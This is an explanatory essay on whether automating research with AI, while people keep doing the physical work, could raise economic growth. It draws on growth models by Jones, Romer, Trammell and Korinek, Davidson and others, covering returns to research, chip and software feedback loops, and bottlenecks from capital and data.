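# Could automating research alone, without robots, speed up economic growth?

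## The claim and the economics behind it

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years. Growth theorists attribute most of this long-run growth to new technology, meaning better ways of turning the same materials and working hours into things people want. They attribute new technology, in turn, to research. AI now does a growing share of research, which raises the question of whether automating research could make the whole economy grow faster.

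The claim examined here is narrow because it leaves physical work to people. AI reads the literature, proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and products, writes software and interprets results, while people still build the factories, carry the materials, and operate and repair the machines. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) also distinguish automating research from automating production. They regard automated production as the surer route to fast growth, since machines that can do all production work can also build more machines. They find the effect of automated research alone harder to predict. It is more likely to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to make growth more explosive than automated production alone would.

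### Three versions of the claim

"Faster growth" can mean a temporary speed-up, a permanently higher growth rate, or hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The table shows income per person, starting at 100. The growth rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Years from the start | No change: 2% a year | Temporary speed-up: 4% for ten years, then 2% | Permanently higher rate: 3% a year | Hyperbolic: starts at 2%, rises in proportion to income |
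|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 148 | 134 | 125 |
| 25 | 164 | 199 | 209 | 200 |
| 40 | 221 | 268 | 326 | 500 |

A temporary speed-up still leaves people permanently richer, which economists call a level effect. In the table, income stays about 21% above the unchanged path even after growth returns to 2%. A temporary speed-up can also last a long time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) attributes more than 80% of American growth since 1950 to changes that cannot go on indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. By that estimate, the United States has been in a temporary speed-up for decades.

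Hyperbolic growth looks unremarkable at first. In the table's last column, income takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then a little over six, and it reaches infinity in year 50. No real economy can do that, so the equation describes growth that accelerates until something it leaves out stops it. Many writers call this explosive growth, but Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the term more loosely for any growth in world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

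After 25 years, the three faster paths in the table are within 5% of one another, even though by then they are growing at 2%, 3% and 4% a year. Income figures from the early decades would therefore be a poor guide to which path the economy was on.

### Why one idea can serve everyone

The case for expecting large gains from research rests on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, as with a loaf of bread or an hour of a surgeon's time. Ideas don't have this limit. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once somebody had worked out the proportions, any number of parents could use them at the same time.

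Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, made this property the foundation of growth theory. His paper *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. With a second factory and another 100 workers, it can double its output without paying for the design again. If the firm had also doubled its engineering time to 20,000 hours, and so designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, doubling all its inputs would have tripled the total storage it produced.

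Economists call this increasing returns to scale. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but one new spreadsheet program can make millions of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, so anything that greatly increases the number of researchers, human or artificial, could in principle raise everyone's income. Using an idea may still be expensive, with requirements ranging from a kitchen for the rehydration recipe to a $10 million factory for the disk drive.

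### Capital, labour and bottlenecks

A bakery illustrates the other terms. Its capital is its ovens, mixers and premises, the lasting things people have made to produce other things. Its labour is the bakers' work. If the owner buys more ovens for the same number of bakers, that is capital deepening, an increase in the machines, buildings and equipment available to each worker. Capital deepening alone runs into diminishing returns, because eventually every baker is busy and another oven would go unused.

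Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of the level of technology. It rises when, for example, the same bakers with the same ovens learn a better method and bake more loaves. Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use round figures for an American economy without AI, in which output and capital each grow by 2% a year, the labour force grows by 0.33%, and labour receives 60% of income. Capital then accounts for 0.8 percentage points of growth (40% of 2) and labour for 0.2 (60% of 0.33), which leaves 1% a year for TFP. This split understates the contribution of technology, because better technology also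 makes it worth investing in more capital.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity in many recipes. Kneading and baking have a low one, because extra kneading can't make up for a missing oven. When the elasticity is below 1, a scarce input limits total output even if the other input is plentiful.

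Suppose kneading and baking each account for half of the bakery's costs, and a machine makes kneading a hundred times as plentiful while baking stays the same. Output rises tenfold if the elasticity is 1, but slightly less than doubles if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even unlimited kneading would only double output. Baking has become a bottleneck, meaning a task that limits the gain from improving other tasks because they cannot easily replace it. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks across the whole economy, though they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

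### The ideas production function

Growth theorists sum up research in a single equation, the ideas production function. In words, technology advances faster when more people do research, and more slowly, for a given number of researchers, when technology is already advanced. In symbols:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of technology, in per cent a year.
- L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, whether people or AI systems.
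- A is the level of technology already reached.
- c is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is the parallelisation parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it grow only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
- β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can achieve. If β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter.

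Old knowledge can still help new researchers when β is positive. The equation concerns proportional gains, and a 1% improvement on an advanced technology is a bigger step than a 1% improvement on a crude one. Jones points out that, in absolute terms, past discoveries make new ones easier whenever β is below 1 and harder only when it is above 1.

Growth stays steady only if research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, which means L^λ must grow at the same rate as A^β. If research effort grows at n per cent a year and technology at g per cent, then λ × n = β × g, so g = (λ/β) × n. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage rise in technology that a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually produces.

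All three versions of the claim follow from what happens to research effort, L. If AI doubles research effort once and effort then resumes its old growth, technology grows faster at first, then slows to its old rate because further advances are harder. This is the temporary speed-up, and it leaves the level of technology 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. If AI makes research effort grow faster permanently, technology also grows faster permanently.

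Hyperbolic growth needs a feedback loop. With AI, better technology raises output, more output pays for more computers, and more computers run more AI researchers, who improve technology further. Research input L then rises with technology A, and whether growth is hyperbolic depends on how λ compares with β. Davidson describes an older loop of this kind, in which new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas, until rising incomes began to lead to smaller families in the late nineteenth century. In his future version, AI replaces human labour in both production and research, whereas the claim without robots relies on replacing it in research alone.

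### Why Jones replaced Romer's equation

In the notation above, Romer's own equation sets λ to 1 and β to 0, which leaves g = c × L. A fixed number of researchers then keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling that number doubles the rate. If that were right, the three versions would no longer be distinct, because any lasting increase in research effort would raise growth permanently, and steadily increasing effort would make growth accelerate without end.

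Romer acknowledged that with β at zero, unbounded growth "is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended setting β to zero by arguing that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities diminishing.

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight trend to the logarithm of American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% after. It stayed this steady even though the number of scientists and engineers in research and development grew exponentially over the postwar decades. Their share of the American workforce tripled between 1950 and 1993, according to Jones (2002).

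Growth rates vary so much from year to year that their averages are imprecise. Comparing 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, Jones could not statistically exclude a rise in average growth of up to 1.88 percentage points. But under Romer's equation, a tripling of research should have tripled growth. Starting from 1.8%, that would be a rise of 3.6 points, far above that limit.

Jones proposed a repair the same year in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). He kept Romer's account of ideas but let β be greater than zero, so that a rising number of researchers could produce a steady rate of progress rather than a rising one. If only people do research, research effort cannot outgrow the population indefinitely, so long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but something outside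 it sets the long-run rate. Other theorists explain the steady growth differently. Jones's version suits the claim about AI because, if the supply of researchers limits growth, machines that can do research relax that limit directly.

### What "without robots" leaves out

"Without robots" here means without general-purpose machines that replace human hands, such as a humanoid robot that can both lay pipe and mend a centrifuge. Computers are allowed, as are telescopes, gene sequencers and specialised laboratory machines that dispense liquids or test samples. Such machines already exist, and people build, load and fix them. Allowing general-purpose robots as well would change the question, because robots that could do all production work would bring rapid growth by building copies of themselves, whether or not research was automated.

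Korinek and colleagues set up their model similarly. In it, AI affects management, professional, sales and office work, but not the work of construction workers and electricians. They assume no rapid advance in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

Automated research still depends on physical work. AI researchers run on chips, and people have to build the chip factories, data centres and power supply. Trammell and Korinek remark that sustaining growth in the very long run may require a growing supply of physical labour to build them.

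### Three replies

One reply is that research is itself partly manual, because experiments require physical work. Romer deliberately left this out to keep the algebra tractable. In his model, only knowledge and trained minds produce new designs, while physical labour and capital "do not enter at all". If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimenting is low, laboratory work becomes the bottleneck when thinking is abundant. Korinek and colleagues include this constraint in their model, where physical tasks hold back research. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which would mean a low λ in the equation.

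Other critics accept that AI could produce many new ideas but doubt that output would rise quickly as a result. Much technology is capital-embodied, meaning that it raises output only once people have built and installed new equipment containing it. A better turbine design, for example, generates no electricity until someone builds the turbine. The strength of this objection depends on how fast human workers can replace and expand the economy's stock of equipment.

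The objection that discoveries will run out depends on β, which measures how steeply ideas get harder to find. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, a vast number of AI researchers would use up the accessible discoveries sooner and then slow down, much as it has taken more and more human researchers to keep growth steady. Romer thought that theory like his could not settle whether research opportunities were dwindling, and called it an empirical question.

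## Growth models in which only research is automated

In semi-endogenous growth models, population growth limits how fast technology can advance in the long run as long as people do all the research. Trammell and Korinek modify such a model so that computers and other capital can do the research, while production still needs people. At the standard estimate of the returns to research, this change raises steady growth only modestly, but it also sets off a temporary boom that could matter far more.

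### Steady growth before and after automation

With human researchers, the stock of ideas A grows at the rate g = c × L^λ × A^(−β), where L is the number of researchers and c, λ and β are constants. The steady growth rate is (λ/β) × n, where n is the population growth rate.

To automate research, Trammell and Korinek replace the number of researchers, L, with the amount of capital, K:

g = c × K^λ × A^(−β)

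The next step is to work out how fast capital grows. They assume that capital and labour cannot easily replace each other in production, so output ends up roughly proportional to A × L, the number of workers multiplied by how effective technology makes each of them. They also assume that capital grows in line with output, because people invest part of what they produce. Capital is then proportional to A × L as well, and substituting this into the equation gives

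g ∝ A^(λ−β) × L^λ

Technology now has two opposing effects on its own growth. It makes the next idea harder to find, as before (the −β), but it also raises output, which pays for more machines to do research (the +λ). Growth is steady when (β − λ) × g = λ × n, so

g = λ/(β − λ) × n

Population growth still matters because people make the goods, including the research machines. The table shows the steady growth rate of technology when the population grows by 1% a year.

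| Returns to research (λ/β) | People do the research | Capital does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 4/5 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 9/10 | 0.9% | 9% |

The standard estimate for the American economy is 1/3, and a higher estimate, 3/5, corrects for changes in researchers' ability.

The last column rises so steeply because each improvement in technology increases research effort, which improves technology further. Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output, capital and research effort each rise by 1%, and with returns of 1/3, the extra research eventually improves technology by another third of a per cent. The next round adds a ninth of a per cent, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. With returns of 3/5, the total is 2.5%. With returns of 1, every round is as large as the one before, so the total has no limit.

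If the population stops growing, steady growth falls to zero in every row of the table, with or without automation. Technology would keep improving, but ever more slowly. Trammell and Korinek conclude that at returns of 1/3, automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population. Population growth of 1% a year is a generous assumption. Davidson notes that United Nations projections show population growth slowing significantly this century.

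### When growth becomes hyperbolic

With a constant population, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β). If β exceeds λ, growth slows as technology advances, and if the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ exceeds β, each advance speeds up the next and growth is hyperbolic.

In the hyperbolic case, the equation reaches infinity after 1/((λ − β) × g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. For example, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, this takes 100 years. Growth in the first decades would look ordinary, reaching only 4% a year after 50 years.

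Davidson's account of economic history explains why the condition has this form. He calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Because ideas are nonrival, growth can accelerate when workers, capital and ideas are all accumulable. All three were accumulable until around 1880, when rising incomes in the richest countries stopped leading to more people. Capital and ideas remained accumulable, but the two alone did not bring increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.

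Davidson's main evidence for this mechanism comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. The regions' ranking by population in 10,000 BCE matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500. Five regions is a small sample, and Davidson notes that other advantages, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate, could explain part of the ranking.

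With AI, an economy could again use extra output to add researchers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this formally in 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, summarise the result as showing that AI that can automate research could raise growth or, under certain conditions, make it hyperbolic. When only research is automated, extra output still can't add production workers, so the feedback from output to growth has to run entirely through ideas. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could also do all production work, growth would be hyperbolic however steeply ideas became harder to find, as long as natural resources did not limit it.

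The threshold depends on how one measures technology. Trammell and Korinek's A multiplies the effectiveness of workers, so a 1% rise in A eventually raises output by 1%. A 1% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) eventually raises output by more than 1%, because it also makes further investment in capital worthwhile. Erdil and Besiroglu use TFP, and growth in their model is hyperbolic if λ/β plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1. They put λ/β at 0.32, so hyperbolic growth needs a capital exponent above 0.68. Reaching that would require AI to take over much of production as well as research. If people keep the production jobs and capital keeps its usual share of about 40% of income, the sum is only 0.72.

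Returns to research, measured in TFP, would therefore have to exceed about 0.6, rather than 1, for automated research alone to cause hyperbolic growth. The standard estimate is well below both thresholds. The higher estimate of 3/5 would about equal the lower threshold if it also referred to TFP.

### How many researchers today's chips could run

All these results describe the long run. In the short run, research effort could rise much faster than output, because companies can redirect computers to research and build more of them. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

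Trammell and Korinek get the estimate by dividing the total computing power of Nvidia's chips by that of a human brain. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the chips could together perform about 3.9 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2024, and the total had been growing 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach about 10^22 by early 2026. For the brain, Trammell and Korinek use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second.

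The result assumes that AI software is as capable and efficient as the brain, and that every chip is used for research. It is also only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computing power. With Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^16, which Erdil and Besiroglu also consider, the same chips would support only 1 million researchers.

Counting other manufacturers raises the number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10^15 simple operations per second at its peak and runs at 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 15 million H100s would match about 24 million brains.

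Ten million virtual researchers would only double the world's research workforce, but the number could grow quickly. Trammell and Korinek note that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, computing power would grow a thousandfold in a little over eight years, even without better software. More recent data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* show the computing power of newly sold chips growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a pace that would bring a thousandfold increase in seven and a half years. Trammell and Korinek also see room for more spending, since information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP.

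### A thousandfold increase in research effort

Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when research effort suddenly becomes 1,000 times as large and then stays constant. Setting the initial level of technology to 1, the ideas production function gives its level after t years:

A^β = 1 + β × 0.01 × 1000^λ × t

The table compares two pairs of parameters that both give returns to research of 1/3. The growth rates are those at the end of each period.

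| Years after the jump | Technology with λ = 1, β = 3 | Growth rate | Technology with λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 times | 32% | 1.3 times | 21% |
| 10 | 6.7 times | 3.3% | 3.2 times | 5.5% |
| 25 | 9.1 times | 1.3% | 5.5 times | 2.5% |

With λ at 1, a thousand times as many researchers initially make progress a thousand times as fast, and technology more than triples in the first year. With λ at 0.5, progress is initially only about 32 times as fast. Either way, growth falls back to 1% a year when technology has become ten times as advanced (1000^(1/3) = 10). This takes 33 years with λ at 1 and 65 years with λ at 0.5. The ratio λ/β therefore determines how much technology advances during the boom, while the separate values of λ and β determine how quickly it does so. If returns to research were higher, at 3/5, technology would be about 63 times as advanced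 by the time growth fell back to 1%.

The boom matters much more than the change in steady growth. At returns of 1/3, automation raises steady growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. From that difference alone, technology would take almost 1,400 years to become ten times as advanced as it would be without automation.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a level effect, or one-off gain, can still bring explosive growth (more than 30% a year, by their definition) if it arrives quickly enough. If the same gain takes many decades, growth may never look unusual. In the example, technology improves by 214% in the first year with λ at 1 and by just under 30% with λ at 0.5.

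Assuming a sudden jump in research effort overstates early progress, because chips take time to build. Suppose research effort instead grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in chip sales, until it reaches 1,000 times its initial level after seven and a half years. With λ at 1, technology would then be 3.2 times as advanced as at the start, having improved by an average of about 17% a year, compared with 1% before. With λ at 0.5, it would be 1.6 times as advanced, having improved by about 6% a year.

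### Where capital has to keep pace with ideas

These figures are for technology, and output would grow as fast only if capital kept up. Trammell and Korinek assume this when they set capital proportional to output and output proportional to A × L. The assumption is reasonable for steady growth, when the economy has time to build the machines and premises that suit its technology, but it fails badly during a boom.

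Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, while annual output was about $29 trillion in 2024. For capital to keep pace with technology that became 3.1 times as advanced in a year, Americans would have to invest about $150 trillion that year, or five times what they produce. Even with λ at 0.5, they would need to invest about $21 trillion, or 70% of a year's output. Western countries have historically saved closer to 20% of their output.

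If the capital stock did not grow, making every worker 3.1 times as effective would roughly double output, assuming that capital receives 40% of income and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise 1.7-fold, and no improvement in workers' effectiveness, however large, could raise it more than 2.5-fold until people had built more capital. A boom in research would therefore raise living standards later than it improved technology, and the delay would depend on how fast people could build capital.

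The delay doesn't change the threshold for hyperbolic growth. Suppose the population is constant, people invest a fixed share of output, and machines never wear out. The growth rate of capital is then proportional to A/K. Multiplying the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of capital raised to the power λ cancels out K:

g_A × (g_K)^λ ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, the right-hand side rises without limit as technology advances, so at least one of the two growth rates must also rise without limit. Slow investment delays the acceleration but does not prevent it. If β exceeds λ, the right-hand side shrinks as technology advances, and growth cannot keep accelerating.

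In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, even investment delays of several years reduce growth only slightly. But that model is more favourable to growth because AI workers also replace people in production, so each round of investment adds to the labour force.

### Why AI research might have higher returns

Economists estimate λ and β from the work of human researchers. Both might differ when AI does the research, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons to expect this. But a modest change would not be enough for hyperbolic growth. If λ starts at 1 and β at 3, either λ would have to triple or β would have to fall by two thirds.

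One reason is that an AI developer can build a larger system whose parts communicate quickly, as well as adding more systems. A human research workforce can grow only by adding separate brains, which exchange information slowly through speech and writing. Doubling the AI's resources might therefore cause less duplication and waiting than doubling the number of human researchers, and λ would then be higher. Trammell and Korinek suggest that returns to scale might even be increasing, with λ above 1. They compare estimating λ from human researchers to estimating the benefits of a larger population while assuming that everyone must live on a separate farm, with no laboratories or cities.

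Larger AI systems might also lower β. In one theory of innovation, new ideas come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the stock of ideas. Trammell and Korinek cite Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl, who argue that ideas may get harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider many of them together. A growing AI model might not have this limit. The argument would not apply in fields where researchers have already found most of what there is to find.

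AI developers could also expand research without lowering average ability, by running many copies of their most capable model. Human research has drawn in a larger share of the population as it has grown, and the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that this has reduced researchers' average ability. The number of researchers therefore overstates the growth in research effort, which makes returns to research look lower than they are. After correcting for this, Ekerdt and Wu estimate λ/β at about 3/5, the higher figure used above. This reason for expecting faster growth has direct evidence, but in Trammell and Korinek's model the higher λ/β raises steady growth to 1.5% a year without making growth hyperbolic.

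They also point to computer chips, where they put returns to research at about 5, and to software, where they put them above 1. Whether fast progress in these fields could speed up the rest of the economy depends on how much it helps other kinds of research, which is a question for models that treat each kind separately.

### Why research may need data from the economy

Trammell and Korinek weigh these reasons against the possibility that technology improves partly through learning by doing. An aircraft maker, for example, learns from building and flying aircraft as well as from designing them. If research needs information from production and cannot easily replace it with more thinking, even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate more of that information.

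They see signs of this in AI itself. Recent models improved rapidly partly because developers found ways to use the huge amount of text and images on the internet. Further large advances may require developers to collect what people learn on the job and keep it up to date. Studies of how AI performance improves with scale also suggest that computing power and data cannot easily replace each other in training.

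This constraint would affect the boom more than steady growth. Information from economic activity presumably grows with output, as the input to automated research already does in Trammell and Korinek's equation, so the formula for steady growth could still hold. But a thousandfold increase in computing power would not bring a thousandfold increase in information about how products and processes perform in use.

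Suppose, for illustration, that thinking and real-world information each account for half the cost of research and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If the supply of information is fixed, unlimited thinking could at most double effective research effort. With returns to research of 1/3, technology would end up about 26% more advanced than otherwise, instead of ten times as advanced.

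## Growth models with separate software, chip and general research

Trammell and Korinek treat all research as one activity in their equation, with returns of about 1/3. Returns in some fields are much higher, and Trammell and Korinek put those for computer chips at about 5. AI runs on chips, so if AI improved chips and better chips ran more AI, this one field might drive growth. An average over all research would hide that effect.

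In the model in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), automating research on AI software is only just enough to keep AI progress accelerating, and it has no effect on economic output until AI also works elsewhere in the economy. This result is more qualified than the quotation that opens their slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), which claims that automated AI research would be "enough" to start intense feedback loops, even if robotics took longer.

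### Four sectors and two loops

The model has three kinds of research and a production sector. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, so the same computers can run more of them. Chip research raises the computing power that a dollar buys. General research raises total factor productivity (TFP) in the rest of the economy. The production sector makes goods and services, and people invest part of this output in computers. In each sector, AI does a share of the tasks and people do the rest.

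The size of the AI workforce depends on how much people spend on computers, how much computing power each dollar buys, and how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run. In the technological loop, software and chip research enlarge the workforce directly, and a larger workforce can do more of both. In the economic loop, AI raises output by doing production work or general research, and people spend part of the extra output on more computers.

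### The condition for explosive growth

Whether growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each field and the share of tasks that AI does, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers. With historical estimates of the returns, the condition is:

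software share + 5 × chip-research share + 0.53 × general-research share + production share > 1

Each share is the fraction of a sector's tasks that AI does. To see where the numbers come from, suppose AI does all the tasks in a sector and the AI workforce grows by 1%.

- In software research, the returns are about 1. Software eventually becomes 1% more efficient, so the same computers can run 1% more AI workers.
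- In chip research, the returns are 5, so a dollar eventually buys 5% more computing power.
- In general research, the returns are much lower. With the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use, TFP eventually rises by 0.32%. Once capital has adjusted, output is higher by 0.32/0.6, or 0.53%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income. People can then buy 0.53% more computers.
- In production, 1% more labour eventually raises output by 1%, once capital has grown to match, and this pays for 1% more computers.

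If AI does only a tenth of the tasks in a sector, the gain is a tenth as large. The sum of the four gains shows how much further the AI workforce grows in the next round after a 1% increase. With AI doing 10% of the tasks everywhere, the sum is 0.75, so a 1% increase leads to a further 0.75%, then 0.56%. These increases shrink toward zero and total about 4%, including the first 1%. If the sum exceeds 1, each increase is larger than the one before.

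| Where AI does part of the work | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| All three kinds of research | 15% |
| All three kinds of research and production | 13% |
| General research only | impossible |

The threshold for software and chips together is 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. For all four sectors it is 1/(1 + 5 + 0.53 + 1), or 13%. Growth rises steeply before AI reaches that threshold. According to the authors' column, the long-run growth rate of output would double if AI did about 8% of tasks in every sector. The column also puts the effect of automating a chip-research task at about ten times that of automating a production task. The coefficients imply that it is five times the effect of automating a production task and about ten times that of automating a general-research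 task.

### Leaving production to people

The 15% threshold in the table applies when AI does no production work. Excluding AI from production raises the threshold by only two percentage points, so in this model, whether growth is steady or explosive depends little on robots.

Without chip research, AI would have to do 65% of the tasks in both software and general research. General research alone falls short even if AI does all of it, because its coefficient is only 0.53. This agrees with the models that use a single equation for research, and with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automated research may not transform growth on its own. The more dramatic result comes almost entirely from the high returns to research in the chip industry.

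Some chip research is physical, but that alone would not prevent explosive growth. Even if people had to do half the tasks, AI could do the other half, and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is still far above the threshold of 1. Physical work would matter much more if it were a bottleneck, but the basic model assumes it is not.

### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues also simulated how long the equations take to reach infinity, a date they call the singularity.

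| Share of tasks that AI does | Sum in the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 80% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |

The economy with fully automated software research has a lower sum than the one with 20% automation everywhere, but arrives three years sooner. The sum determines whether the rounds grow, but the date also depends on how quickly each sector is already advancing. In software, the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, according to the estimate the authors cite, while TFP grows by about 1% a year. If the sum is only just above 1, the wait can be many decades.

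These dates come from equations in which every improvement feeds back immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that they depend heavily on this assumption, because real feedback loops run in cycles that take time. If cycles cannot be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any period, so the economy cannot become infinitely large by a fixed date, however much each cycle improves on the last. A true singularity would require the length of a cycle to shrink quickly towards zero.

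Ord recounts an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of chips in two years. Running on the faster chips, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on, so chips become infinitely fast after four years. If making a new generation of chips always took at least six months, chips would instead be 16 times as fast after four years. Their speed would then quadruple every year, which would still be extraordinary progress, but at a constant rate.

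Ord thinks a sequence like this is quite plausible for AI. Growth would accelerate as machines replaced people in the research cycle, settle at a much faster constant rate once the cycle could not get any shorter, and eventually level off. A six-year singularity is therefore best read as a sign that, under the model's assumptions, growth would accelerate strongly within the decade, but it does not show how far the acceleration would go.

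### How close AI research is to the threshold

AI already does a good deal of software research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development work AI did largely on its own, with people giving only broad supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If the software share in the condition for explosive growth were also 26%, AI would need to do about 11% of the tasks in each of the other three sectors to meet it. With only 5% elsewhere, as in the simulations, the software share would have to reach 67%. One company's count of completed work only loosely matches the model's share of tasks, but it suggests how quickly the software share could rise.

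Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test the software loop more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Gaining one point takes algorithms roughly 15% more efficient, which they estimate takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

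Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. In February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, the gain was not clearly above zero. Its models improved by 16 points over about the same period, which implies a productivity gain of 9% per point. That is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they expect the gain per point is increasing. Their calculation leaves out the chip and economic loops, partly because those are slower.

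### Why output may not respond

Davidson and colleagues find that output growth does not change when AI does only software research. The AI workforce may expand enormously, but it only writes better AI software. People build houses and develop medicines as before, so there is no extra output with which to buy computers. By the arithmetic above, adding chip research would make computing far cheaper, but output growth would still not change until AI took on general research or production.

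Even then, output could rise little compared with the progress in AI. If AI does 5% of the tasks in both general research and production, each doubling of the AI workforce eventually raises output by about 5%. For output to grow by 30% in a year, the threshold Davidson set in 2021 for explosive growth, the AI workforce would have to grow roughly thirtyfold in that year, and capital and general research would have to respond immediately.

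Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why output might lag. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A system could therefore become very good at improving its own software but remain poor at work with slower or less clear feedback, so it would not be much use in general research. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

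The economic loop can still operate inside a single company when GDP isn't growing. An AI developer with a better product earns more and buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though outside investors pay for most of their spending. But without growth in the wider economy, AI companies can buy more computers only by taking a larger share of what people already produce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this limit one of the best arguments against a lasting acceleration.

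### Building the chips and data centres

Physical work enters the feedback loops at very different points. Better software requires almost none. Chan and colleagues note that developers can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Chip research depends only partly on physical work. AI can design circuits for existing factories without any, although people still have to make the chips. New manufacturing processes need trial production and new machinery. The most advanced chips today depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Ord estimates that designing a successor to that technology would take decades. Redesigning the software tools around an AI model can take seconds. Chip research, which has the largest coefficient in the condition, therefore belongs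 to one of the slowest loops. Its coefficient of 5 measures what research eventually yields, and it reflects a history in which engineers developed new manufacturing processes as well as new designs. If AI sped up only the design work, the returns might be lower.

People also have to build whatever the economic loop pays for. In the model, people can turn output into computers at a steady rate, but a sudden rise in spending would require many more electricians, construction workers and chip-factory technicians, who take time to train. A lack of permission to build can also limit construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

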